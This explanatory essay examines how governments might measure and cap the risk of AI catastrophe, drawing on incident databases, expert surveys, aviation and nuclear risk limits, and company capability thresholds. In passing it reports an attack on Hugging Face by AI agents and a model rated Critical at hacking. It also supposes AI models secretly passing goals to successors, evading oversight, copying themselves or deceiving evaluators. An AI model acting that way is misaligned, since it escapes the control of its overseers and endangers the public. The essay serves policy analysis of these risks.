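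The last property is gradual change. Jackson and colleagues warn that improvements in AI can shift the probability of harm suddenly. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning that people saw, but they disagreed about how much notice the world will get. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Globaia's *Real-world incident record*, doubted that so clear a warning would come again, because these agents had not tried hard to conceal what they were doing. She also wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", but this was an impression, and there is no scale for checking the 50%.

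### Counting incidents

A count of AI incidents is the closest thing AI has to an emissions inventory, because anyone can compile one and incidents can be added together. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also counts incidents, and its count is far higher. Its monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average of 326 a month is nearly the database's total for all of 2025. The database relies on human editors, who work slowly and draw mostly on English-language media, while the OECD's software collects news reports in many languages. Both counts have risen steeply, which suggests a real increase, but neither shows how large it is.

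In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations that reported an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Whether AI incidents appear to have become more common therefore depends on which figure one uses.

Reporting effort affects what enters the database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. After seeing reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, including 14 of the 25 on political influence. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The batch also includes a 2023 failure of Google's earthquake alerts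 in Turkey, which entered the database more than three years later.

The AI Incident Database (2026) says it records only a fraction of AI incidents, which are underreported. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, which republishes the counts, adds that there is no agreed standard for what makes an incident serious.

Incident counts would be misleading in a stocktake. The signatories of the Paris Call have promised to share information about serious incidents. If they do, the count will rise, and the agreement will appear to be failing even if it is working.

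Even with better reporting, a count of incidents would not reflect how severe each one was. In the summer batch, a name-reading system that skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona counts as one entry. So does a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system was reportedly involved.

Insurers handle this by modelling two things separately, how many events occur and how large each one is. Carpenter and colleagues write the total loss over a period as

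X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events up to time t and each Z is the loss from one of them. An incident count estimates N. A catastrophe depends on the largest values of Z, and a record made up mostly of small events contains almost no information about those. The largest events may not even have the same causes. Deepfake scams and similar frauds account for 27 of the 148 entries, more than any other group, and halving them would lower the count without making an engineered pandemic any less likely.

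Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem," after the Roman poet, for the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones. Incident records are still useful for showing where safeguards fail, and people can learn a great deal from a near miss like the one at Hugging Face. But a government cannot judge from the number of recorded incidents how close the world is to disaster.

### Averaging expert opinion

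If there is no record to consult, governments could ask experts. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, and a tenth gave 25% or more. It also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance between 10% and 25%, and that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts it above 50%.

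Katja Grace and colleagues asked different survey respondents differently worded questions. The median answer was 5% among those asked about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 10% among those asked about the same outcome caused by a human failure to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined, and the higher answer came from the wording.

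In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI specialists and superforecasters, people who had predicted other events unusually well. The median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of debate, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to narrow the gap.

One response is to average the answers, but the result depends on the method. For example, 0.38%, 3% and 50% (a stand-in for Hinton's estimate) have a mean of about 18% and a median of 3%. Many forecasters prefer to average the odds on a logarithmic scale, which gives about 5%. A government could therefore put the estimated risk above or below a 10% limit by changing the formula.

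Averaging thermometer readings works because technicians have checked each thermometer against a known temperature, and because the errors are mostly unrelated. Neither is true of experts on AI catastrophe. There are no outcomes to check their estimates against, they read the same papers and talk to one another, and people who think the danger is small are less likely to spend their careers on it. A larger survey would measure the average opinion more precisely but wouldn't bring it closer to the true probability.

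Changes in the estimates over time would be no easier to interpret. Hinton's estimate was once close to Amodei's. The danger may have grown since then, or Hinton may have reassessed a danger that hadn't changed. Forecasters also have to guess what governments will do, so changes in the average estimate would partly reflect their expectations about the agreement under review.

### What researchers say about their own methods

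Researchers who build AI risk models acknowledge these limits. Jackson and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling without defining it, and that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is. They held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, where participants saw tests as useful for showing that a capability exists but much less useful for showing how likely it is to do damage.

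Modellers fill the gaps with expert judgement, and because experts are scarce, some have begun to use language models as simulated experts. The workshop paper notes that this is circular, since the language models would share their design with the systems whose danger they estimate.

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on managing risks from frontier AI and described risk modelling in the field as nascent. Modellers have no relevant historical data for loss of control. They also warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of danger, as they would with a single global figure.

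Song and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025, after a conference in Singapore with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from Chinese institutes. They reported that methods for measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. A test may measure a model's skill at taking tests, its results may not carry over to real use, and it may fail to capture an abstract quality such as deception. They called for research to fix these problems.

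The three documents are not independent. Stephen Casper of MIT worked on both the Singapore text and the review, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit that builds risk models, worked on both the review and the workshop paper. Even so, risk modellers have an incentive to present their methods as ready for use, so their doubts about those methods deserve more weight than their optimism.

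### How far the difference matters

Global average temperature is itself a proxy for the harms of climate change, and Carpenter and colleagues list several other quantities that climate scientists track, including sea level and species extinctions. It would therefore be unfair to require an AI measure to capture catastrophe directly. But a proxy is useful only if it is reliably linked to the harm it stands for. Researchers can check how coral reefs or heat deaths respond to rising temperature because both are already responding. An AI proxy would need a similar check, but catastrophe does not happen in small increments that researchers could compare with changes in the proxy.

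Uncertainty about the link to harm is no reason to refuse a target for AI, since governments adopted climate targets before the science was precise. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* recounts that the IPCC, founded in 1988, took seven years to conclude that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". European ministers adopted 2 °C the following year, before anyone could easily convert it into emissions. But the ministers were limiting a quantity that was already measured. Keeling's CO2 record was almost forty years old, and thermometer records went back more than a century. An AI target would also need a measurable quantity to limit.

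The most promising argument is that AI risk models are improving. Engineers have estimated the chance of an unprecedented disaster before. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI have adapted this approach to AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, modellers choose a scenario and split it into the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage that follows. They set a baseline from historical data, ask experts how an AI model's test scores should change each figure, and run simulations to estimate a range for yearly damage. Steve Barrett and colleagues have applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

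Cyberattacks suit this method because many of their steps happen every day, as pump and valve failures did in the nuclear industry. Researchers can also test individual steps, for example by measuring how much further novices get in a hacking exercise with a model's help. For loss of control, there are no such everyday failures to study, although the incidents of 2026 may be the first.

Workshop participants argued that several imperfect models could still help if the same safeguard reduced the risk most in all of them, even when their estimates of total risk differed widely. That would be enough for a regulator choosing between safeguards, but not for a stocktake, which depends on the total.

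The totals are also flawed because they depend on how many scenarios someone has thought to include. Carpenter and colleagues propose expanding the list systematically, with one team writing detailed catastrophe scenarios and insurance underwriters estimating their probability and cost. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The proposal is a sensible way to find overlooked dangers, but each new scenario would raise the estimated total even though nothing in the world had changed, much as Atherton's search of the Kosovo press raised the incident count.

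For this reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may produce only lower bounds, which can show that the world has passed a limit but not that the world is still below that limit.

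## A global budget for the probability of AI catastrophe

Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical limits on disasters that are rare or have never happened, so the lack of past AI catastrophes does not by itself rule out a limit for AI. Governments could agree on a risk budget, the total probability of catastrophe that all developers may create over a stated period. They would then divide it into risk thresholds, each limiting the risk from one developer, model or activity. At a stocktake, they would add up the estimated risks and compare the total with the budget, much as UNEP compares countries' climate pledges with a path to 1.5 °C.

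### How regulators limit aircraft and reactor accidents

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects any catastrophic failure in an aircraft's systems to have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight-hour. The FAA's current guidance for manufacturers, *AC 25.1309-1B*, defines a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Engineers predict how many times the failure will occur over the working life of every aircraft of that type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

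The one-in-a-billion figure is a share of a larger one, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains. The goal for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million flight-hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each failure gets a hundredth of the total:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

This is a small risk budget, and it is easier to manage because a single manufacturer is responsible for all 100 shares. The FAA began assigning probabilities to failures in 1982 so that aircraft would not become more dangerous as designers added more safety-critical systems. An AI agreement would need to do something similar as the number of powerful models grows.

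The FAA wants the numbers to supplement engineers' judgement, and a design that meets them may still fall short. Manufacturers must also assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. If they cannot show that several failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure.

Britain's nuclear regulator uses two limits for a member of the public's yearly chance of death, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

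The operator also has to prove that the plant is safe. Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's consultation draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the operator is responsible for the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and inspectors judge whether it is adequate.

A limit on individual risk does not distinguish between an accident that kills one person and one that kills a whole town. Regulators therefore also use F/N diagrams, which plot the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people against N. Risks above a downward-sloping line on the chart are unacceptable. If the line falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, it allows the same expected number of deaths at every scale, and a steeper line is stricter about large disasters. EDF Energy's *Sub-chapter 15.5*, part of the safety case for the UK EPR, the British version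 of the European EPR reactor, estimates both the risk to any one person off the site and the yearly frequency of accidents that could eventually kill more than 100 people.

Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* finds that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk and companies have to prove they meet it. AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable and whether they have exceeded it.

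### The case for risk thresholds in AI

Koessler and colleagues considered whether AI companies should adopt limits like these. For example, a company might decide that a new model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage. In 2024 companies were instead setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. The companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that was.

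Risk thresholds would let companies treat different dangers consistently. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may accept far more risk in one field than in the other without noticing, but it can measure both risks in expected deaths. Risk thresholds would also stop a company from deciding how much risk is acceptable after seeing its estimate. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that this would strengthen the company's incentive to produce a low estimate. This is a serious problem in AI, where estimates are much easier to manipulate than a published limit.

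They also acknowledge that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate, partly because the same general-purpose model has so many uses, good and bad. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think that, until risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

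Companies and governments have not even gone that far. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define them by capabilities instead of probabilities. Before the Paris summit, *AI risk thresholds*, a policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, urged governments to agree on interim thresholds described in words, such as a model being able to copy itself, and put numbers on them later. The summit did not do this. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that leading companies still use capability thresholds to decide what risk is acceptable.

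The European Union's code of practice requires companies to set criteria for acceptable risk and leave a safety margin. But a company can express its risk estimate as a probability, a score or a word such as "moderate", and no one could add up different companies' "moderate" risks in a stocktake.

Many companies also measure only the risk that a new model adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's latest model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this could let total risk rise unnoticed. If the limits allowed each release to add 10% to the existing risk, ten releases could multiply the risk by 2.6 without any company exceeding its limit.

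### Two very different numbers

There is no official limit, and two proposed limits differ widely. The stricter one arose from a dispute about a physics experiment. Around 2000, the Brookhaven laboratory in New York was preparing to collide gold nuclei at high energy, and some people feared that the collisions could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also used the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of similar collisions, caused by cosmic rays, to calculate upper bounds on the risk. One team put the risk below one in 50 million over the experiment's ten years and called this a "safe and stringent" bound.

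The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). A one in 50 million risk of killing all 6 billion people then alive amounts to 120 expected deaths, and no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He argued that anyone relying on an upper bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the true risk were that high.

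Kent then worked out what limit would be consistent with existing safety policy. Britain's radiation protection board required operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million per year. Kent took a typical case to be an accident that kills about five people. The same expected number of deaths, spread over the whole population, gives

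10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

Most people consider one disaster that kills a thousand people at least as bad as a thousand accidents that kill one person each, so Kent concluded that the acceptable risk of killing everyone must be far below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. That limit counts only people alive today. If 10 billion people, each living 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit would fall by a factor of 10 million, to 10⁻²².

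Kent concedes that including future lives is controversial. He also thinks it is partly fair to object that he counts the harms of a risk but not the benefits. This objection is stronger for AI, which might save a great many lives, than for a collider. But a large benefit could only justify accepting the risk, not make it negligible.

The other proposal allows about 300 trillion times as much risk. In August 2026, AI Futures Project, a US non-profit that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out several ways for the US government to slow AI development. The organisation thinks the ideal rule would be a maximum level of risk for each company, for example less than 1% existential risk per month. By existential risk it means an irreversible AI takeover, which is narrower than AI catastrophe in general.

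It derived the 1% as an illustration. It supposed that AI would take 1.5 years, at full speed, to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It assumed a 75% chance of a takeover during that period without regulation and perhaps 40% with it, which the team thought was about as low as the United States could get while staying ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and a risk of 0.94% in each compounds to 40%. The same calculation for the unregulated case gives 2.5% per company-month.

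Kent therefore started from the risk that society accepts elsewhere, while AI Futures Project started from the level of risk it believed the United States could achieve alone. The team calls its own limit "enormously high" and contrasts it with the FAA's one in a billion. A fairer comparison is the goal for a whole aircraft, one accident in 10 million hours. A risk of 1% per month is about 1.4 in 100,000 per hour, or 140 times that goal, and a plane crash kills at most a few hundred people, far fewer than an AI catastrophe could.

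There is still a good case for a risk limit. If a company caught a model secretly trying to pass its own goals to its successor, the government would want the company to withdraw the model, but a limit on computing power would only slow the company down. A risk limit would give the company a reason to withdraw the model, or to use a safer design that is ten times less efficient, because either would lower its estimated risk.

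### What the monthly limits add up to

If a developer has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given month, it gets through the month without one with probability 1 − p. For n developers over T months, the total risk is

1 − (1 − p)^(nT).

If three developers each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe every month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42%. The total rises quickly with more developers or more time, and a low limit on it allows each developer only a very small risk.

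| Developers | Months | Monthly risk for each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 1% | 42% |
| 3 | 30 | 1% | 60% |
| 10 | 18 | 1% | 84% |
| 3 | 120 | 1% | 97% |
| 3 | 120 | 0.0028% | 1% |
| 10 | 120 | 0.0008% | 1% |

A monthly limit therefore sets a total budget only if someone also fixes the number of developers and the number of months. AI Futures Project's 1% monthly limit fits its 40% total only if the dangerous period still lasts about 18 months, but the rule is meant to slow companies down, which would lengthen that period. The team thinks the United States has room to slow down by about a year, which would extend the period to about 30 months. If all three companies used their full allowance for 30 months, the total would be 60%, and keeping it at 40% would require a monthly limit of 0.57%.

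The formula assumes that the developers' risks are independent. If their models always failed together, the 18-month total would be about 17%. Similarity between models therefore lowers the total if the estimates are right, but it also makes it more likely that all the estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the true monthly figure were 3% for each developer, the formula would give a total of 81%.

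The months may not be independent either. Suppose assessors think the risk per developer per month is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The average is 1%, but the total risk over 18 months is 33%, which is lower than if the months were independent, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero in every month.

A developer could also stay under its own risk threshold while increasing the risk from other developers. AI Futures Project notes that a rival can steal a company's model, or distil it by training a new model on its outputs, and that this would be hard to account for in short-term assessments of one company.

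Unlike CO2, past risk does not accumulate. Carbon emitted in 2026 will still be warming the planet in 2100, so a country that has used up its carbon budget has done lasting damage. A month of AI development that carried a 1% risk and ended safely may have no lasting effect. Suppose governments adopted a 1% budget for ten years and used 0.9% in the first nine without a catastrophe. The budget would allow only 0.1% in the last year, but the earlier risk would give them no reason to be stricter in that year than in the first. A carbon budget follows from physics, whereas a limit on total AI risk would be a convention that governments could easily revise.

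### Who would estimate the risk

AI Futures Project would have the government appoint several independent assessors and give them the same access to each company as its employees have. Each assessor would forecast the company's risk over a coming period, and the official figure would be an average of the forecasts, weighted the same way for every company. This would make it harder to favour one company, but the choice of assessors would still largely determine the result. If four assessors estimated 0.1% and a fifth estimated 5%, an equally weighted average would be 1.08%, just over the limit. Replacing the fifth assessor with someone who agreed with the others would lower it to 0.1%.

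The proposal lists several weaknesses. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and it is hard to build an institution that resists such pressure. A badly run system could displace simpler rules that are harder to game. Because the estimates rest on judgement, a government could also use them to punish a company it disliked, and the company would have trouble proving bias. Assessors would also need a definition of takeover. A late one, such as a billion deaths, would be met only after governments had lost the power to act, and an early one, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off a data centre, is vague. METR already assesses companies' risks with their cooperation, but its report contains no probabilities.

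Independence is hard to secure even for ordinary audits. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many early AI audits the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block unfavourable results. Proposed remedies include shared funding, assignments that rotate among assessors approved by a regulator, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

The collider dispute shows what can happen without them. Brookhaven chose the physicists who assessed its experiment. After Kent's criticism, one team withdrew its claim that the bounds alone were reassuring. But Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiment based partly on the original version of the team's assessment, and in 2003 the laboratory's website still linked to that version.

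AI Futures Project acknowledges that it would be even harder to find assessors whom both the United States and China would trust. Each government would probably appoint its own, so a stocktake would have to reconcile two totals, with no record of past catastrophes to check them against.

### Whether anyone could see that the budget was exceeded

Aviation regulators can check their limit on total crash risk against actual crashes. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies 10 million hours in a little over three years. If system failures caused five crashes in that time, the regulator would know something was wrong. It could not check the limit for a single type of failure this way, because a failure that occurs once in a billion hours would occur less than once in 300 years for that fleet. Regulators can accept such a limit because engineers know how often individual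 parts fail, and because a large error would show up in the total number of crashes.

For AI, neither check is available. Suppose three companies each run the permitted risk of 1% a month. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 70%. If each were secretly running three times that risk, the chance would still be 33%, so a quiet year is only about twice as likely when companies comply as when they run triple the permitted risk. Even a catastrophe would not prove a breach, because there is a 30% chance of one within a year when every company complies.

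Kent's limit would be even harder to check. By the usual statistical rule, 300 years without a catastrophe would show that the annual chance was below 1%, but showing that it was below 10⁻¹⁵ would take 3 million billion years. Only a theoretical argument like the one about the collider could support such a figure, and AI developers have no comparable argument.

### How to divide the budget, and who would have to agree

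Each way of dividing a global budget favours someone. Suppose there are two frontier developers in the United States and one in China. Equal shares for each developer would give the United States two-thirds of the permitted risk. Equal shares for each country would let the Chinese developer take twice as much risk as each American one. Shares proportional to population would give China about 80%. Any new developer would force the others to accept less or push the total over the budget. German judges and the Dutch court that ruled on Shell had trouble dividing a carbon budget, even though carbon emissions are easier to measure than AI risk.

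Countries can set different risk limits when the danger is mostly national. According to Behrens and Özcan, American regulators allow a reactor core-damage risk of one in 10,000 per year, ten times the French limit. With AI, people in both countries would face the risk that the looser limit allows.

AI Futures Project's limit would also move in the wrong direction for a shared budget. The team would tighten it if China regulated its companies similarly and relax it if China accelerated, which may be sensible for a country worried about falling behind. Under a global budget, however, when one country takes more risk, the others have to take less, and neither government is likely to accept that without an enforceable agreement.

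The hardest question is who could consent to a risk above zero. A total risk of 1% over ten years is about 0.1% a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would be ten times the annual risk of death that British nuclear rules treat as unacceptable for a member of the public. Everyone on Earth would bear this risk, including people in countries with no AI companies, who would probably benefit less.

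Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds, and note that regulators can consult the public, as American nuclear regulators have done. But a national regulator answers only to its own country. The nearest precedent for one country accepting a risk on everyone's behalf, the first atomic bomb test, is not encouraging. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project, reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Kent found no calculation that could have produced this figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made it up.

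AI companies already take risks without asking anyone, so the lack of consent is not an argument against a limit. On AI Futures Project's assumptions, its limit would cut the chance of a takeover from 75% to 40%, a great improvement if the assumptions are right. But a government could sign such a limit as an emergency measure without agreeing that 40% is acceptable. A collective goal should state what the parties want, and few governments would want to tell their citizens they were aiming for a 40% chance of disaster, or even 1%.

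When a hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, allows its inspectors to concentrate on the hazard itself, meaning how much harm the plant could do. The AI equivalent would be to limit what models can do, which evaluators can at least test.

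## Capability ceilings as a shared limit

A capability ceiling is a limit, defined by tests, on what AI systems should be able to do. Unlike a risk budget, it would not require adding up probabilities. If governments agreed that no model should be able to design a pandemic virus, for example, a single model with that ability would breach the ceiling, so the world's position would depend on whichever model was best at designing viruses.

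No government or company has set a ceiling of that kind. What companies have are capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards.

### How a threshold works

To set a capability ceiling, a developer names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and commits to a duty if a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves AI, and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a Critical model as one that could open new ones. A model is Critical at hacking if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets.

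OpenAI applied this definition in August 2026 to an unreleased model called Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

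Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The pause covered the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. An attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI models in July had contributed to these decisions, so the threshold was not the only cause.

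On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company confirmed that the model was Critical. It then released Astra with stronger safeguards.

The threshold therefore had real effects, but it did not stop OpenAI from building or selling the model. The company also seems to have worked out much of its response during those weeks. When OpenAI adopted the current framework in 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified what a Critical rating would require.

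### What companies and governments promised in Seoul

Most company thresholds follow from the Seoul summit of May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, shows that the 16 original signatories promised to choose thresholds, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close each model is to them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep its risk below the threshold. That last promise is a ceiling, though each company decides where it lies and whether its safeguards are good enough.

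The companies also agreed that their thresholds should align with international agreements their home governments had joined. No international threshold existed, but the next day 27 countries and the European Union promised to work on one in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to identify the point at which risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in Paris. They had in mind models that might give meaningful help to non-state groups trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or that might evade human oversight, for instance by copying themselves without permission.

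The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the statement as the first agreement between countries to develop shared thresholds. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement, although one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, signed the company commitments.

The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no thresholds. Three days before it opened, EU officials circulated the text for adoption, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which acknowledges the voluntary commitments made in Seoul but does not build on them. Transformer's commentary *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the United States and Britain refused to sign the final version, and accuses the organisers of ignoring the Seoul promises entirely. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*,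 from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city because the official programme had no room for them.

The governments had dropped the only official process that might have produced a shared limit. They did not break a commitment by doing so, because they had stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals. The companies were left with their own limits, and eight of the twenty that had signed by late 2025 had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

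### One model, six thresholds

Company thresholds would still be useful in a stocktake if they meant roughly the same thing. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the hacking thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. The wording differs enough that the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's.

Suppose a model helps a talented computer science student find unknown flaws in a power company's software and use them to cause a blackout. The student has a substantial chance of success with three months and $1 million of computation, but has to guide the model at each stage. A rival's model, free to download, gives nearly the same help. The table applies six companies' thresholds to this case.

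| Company and level | What crosses the threshold | The example model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention | Below, because the student guides it |
| Meta | Automates a whole attack on a fully patched corporate network, or finds and exploits flaws that would take experts a month | Below, for the same reason |
| Amazon, Critical | Gives a moderately skilled attacker material help beyond publicly available tools | Probably below, because a public model is nearly as good |
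| Google, Critical | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Unclear without an estimate of the harm |
| Microsoft, High | Gives a low- to medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Probably above |
| Magic, Critical | Gives such a student, with that time and money, a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure | Above |

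Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Amazon compares its model with what is already public, so one company's release can move another company's model from above the threshold to below it. Jackson and colleagues would rather compare a model with what people could do without AI. The companies also use words such as "meaningful" and "material" without defining them.

A few companies have set numerical thresholds. Magic's include a tenfold fall in the cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework proposed rating a model high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

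The duties also differ. Some companies focus on protecting model weights and restricting who can use a model, while others rely on monitoring after release, or on training the model to refuse and filtering its answers. A stocktake that counted "thresholds crossed" would add up different dangers that triggered different responses. It would also depend on rules that the companies can rewrite. The Seoul commitments allow a company to change its approach if it explains why in public, and eleven days after admitting that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework. The revision may be justified, but outsiders will not be able to measure its effect as they could with UNEP's new path to 1.5 °C.

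Even identical thresholds would miss some of the danger, because they apply to one model at a time. Jackson and colleagues warn that a focus on spectacular new attacks can distract companies from ordinary ones that AI makes easier to carry out. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in about a month, with ransom demands of up to $500,000. Thousands of such criminals could do enormous damage with models rated well below Critical.

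### Red lines and checkpoints

A shared ceiling would need the same definition for everyone. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in 2025, urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, with clear definitions and "robust enforcement mechanisms". It asked them to build on existing treaties and companies' voluntary promises, so that every advanced developer would be held to the same thresholds. The call lists dangers, including engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, but leaves governments to decide where to set the limits. The agreements that governments signed in the autumn of 2026 contain no such limits.

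Amodei made a related proposal in September 2026, which Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, described in the Indian Express. An independent evaluator would work inside each AI company with continuing access to models in training, so it could test for dangerous capabilities during development. Checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. The proposal would fix a weakness of the Seoul system, in which each company decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold it set.

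It is unclear whether China would accept the checkpoints. In the same essay, Amodei argued for blocking chip sales to China and for stopping other developers from training their models on American models' answers without permission. China's foreign ministry replied that spreading threat narratives would disrupt global AI governance, but took no position on the checkpoints. Chinese standards officials worry about some of the same abilities. In their latest safety framework, which is only guidance, they list models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and ask developers to validate safety during training. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. Regulators can inspect training data, algorithms and risks before launch, but the rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role during development. Zhao also notes that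 publishing a model's weights for anyone to download may not count as offering a service.

The overlap in the two countries' lists is encouraging, and a list of abilities that no model should have would be easier to negotiate than a probability of catastrophe. However, a model either has a listed ability or does not, so reviewers could report that no model had crossed a line but not how far away the nearest one was. Climate negotiators in Dubai knew how far they had to go, and a similar figure for AI would require a scale.

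### A single index as the limit

The most developed candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from models' scores on dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests. Few models have taken all of them, and an average would favour models that took only the easy ones. Epoch therefore uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. In simplified form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

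1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all these quantities together, choosing the values that best fit the scores it has. Each model's C, put on a convenient scale, is its index value.

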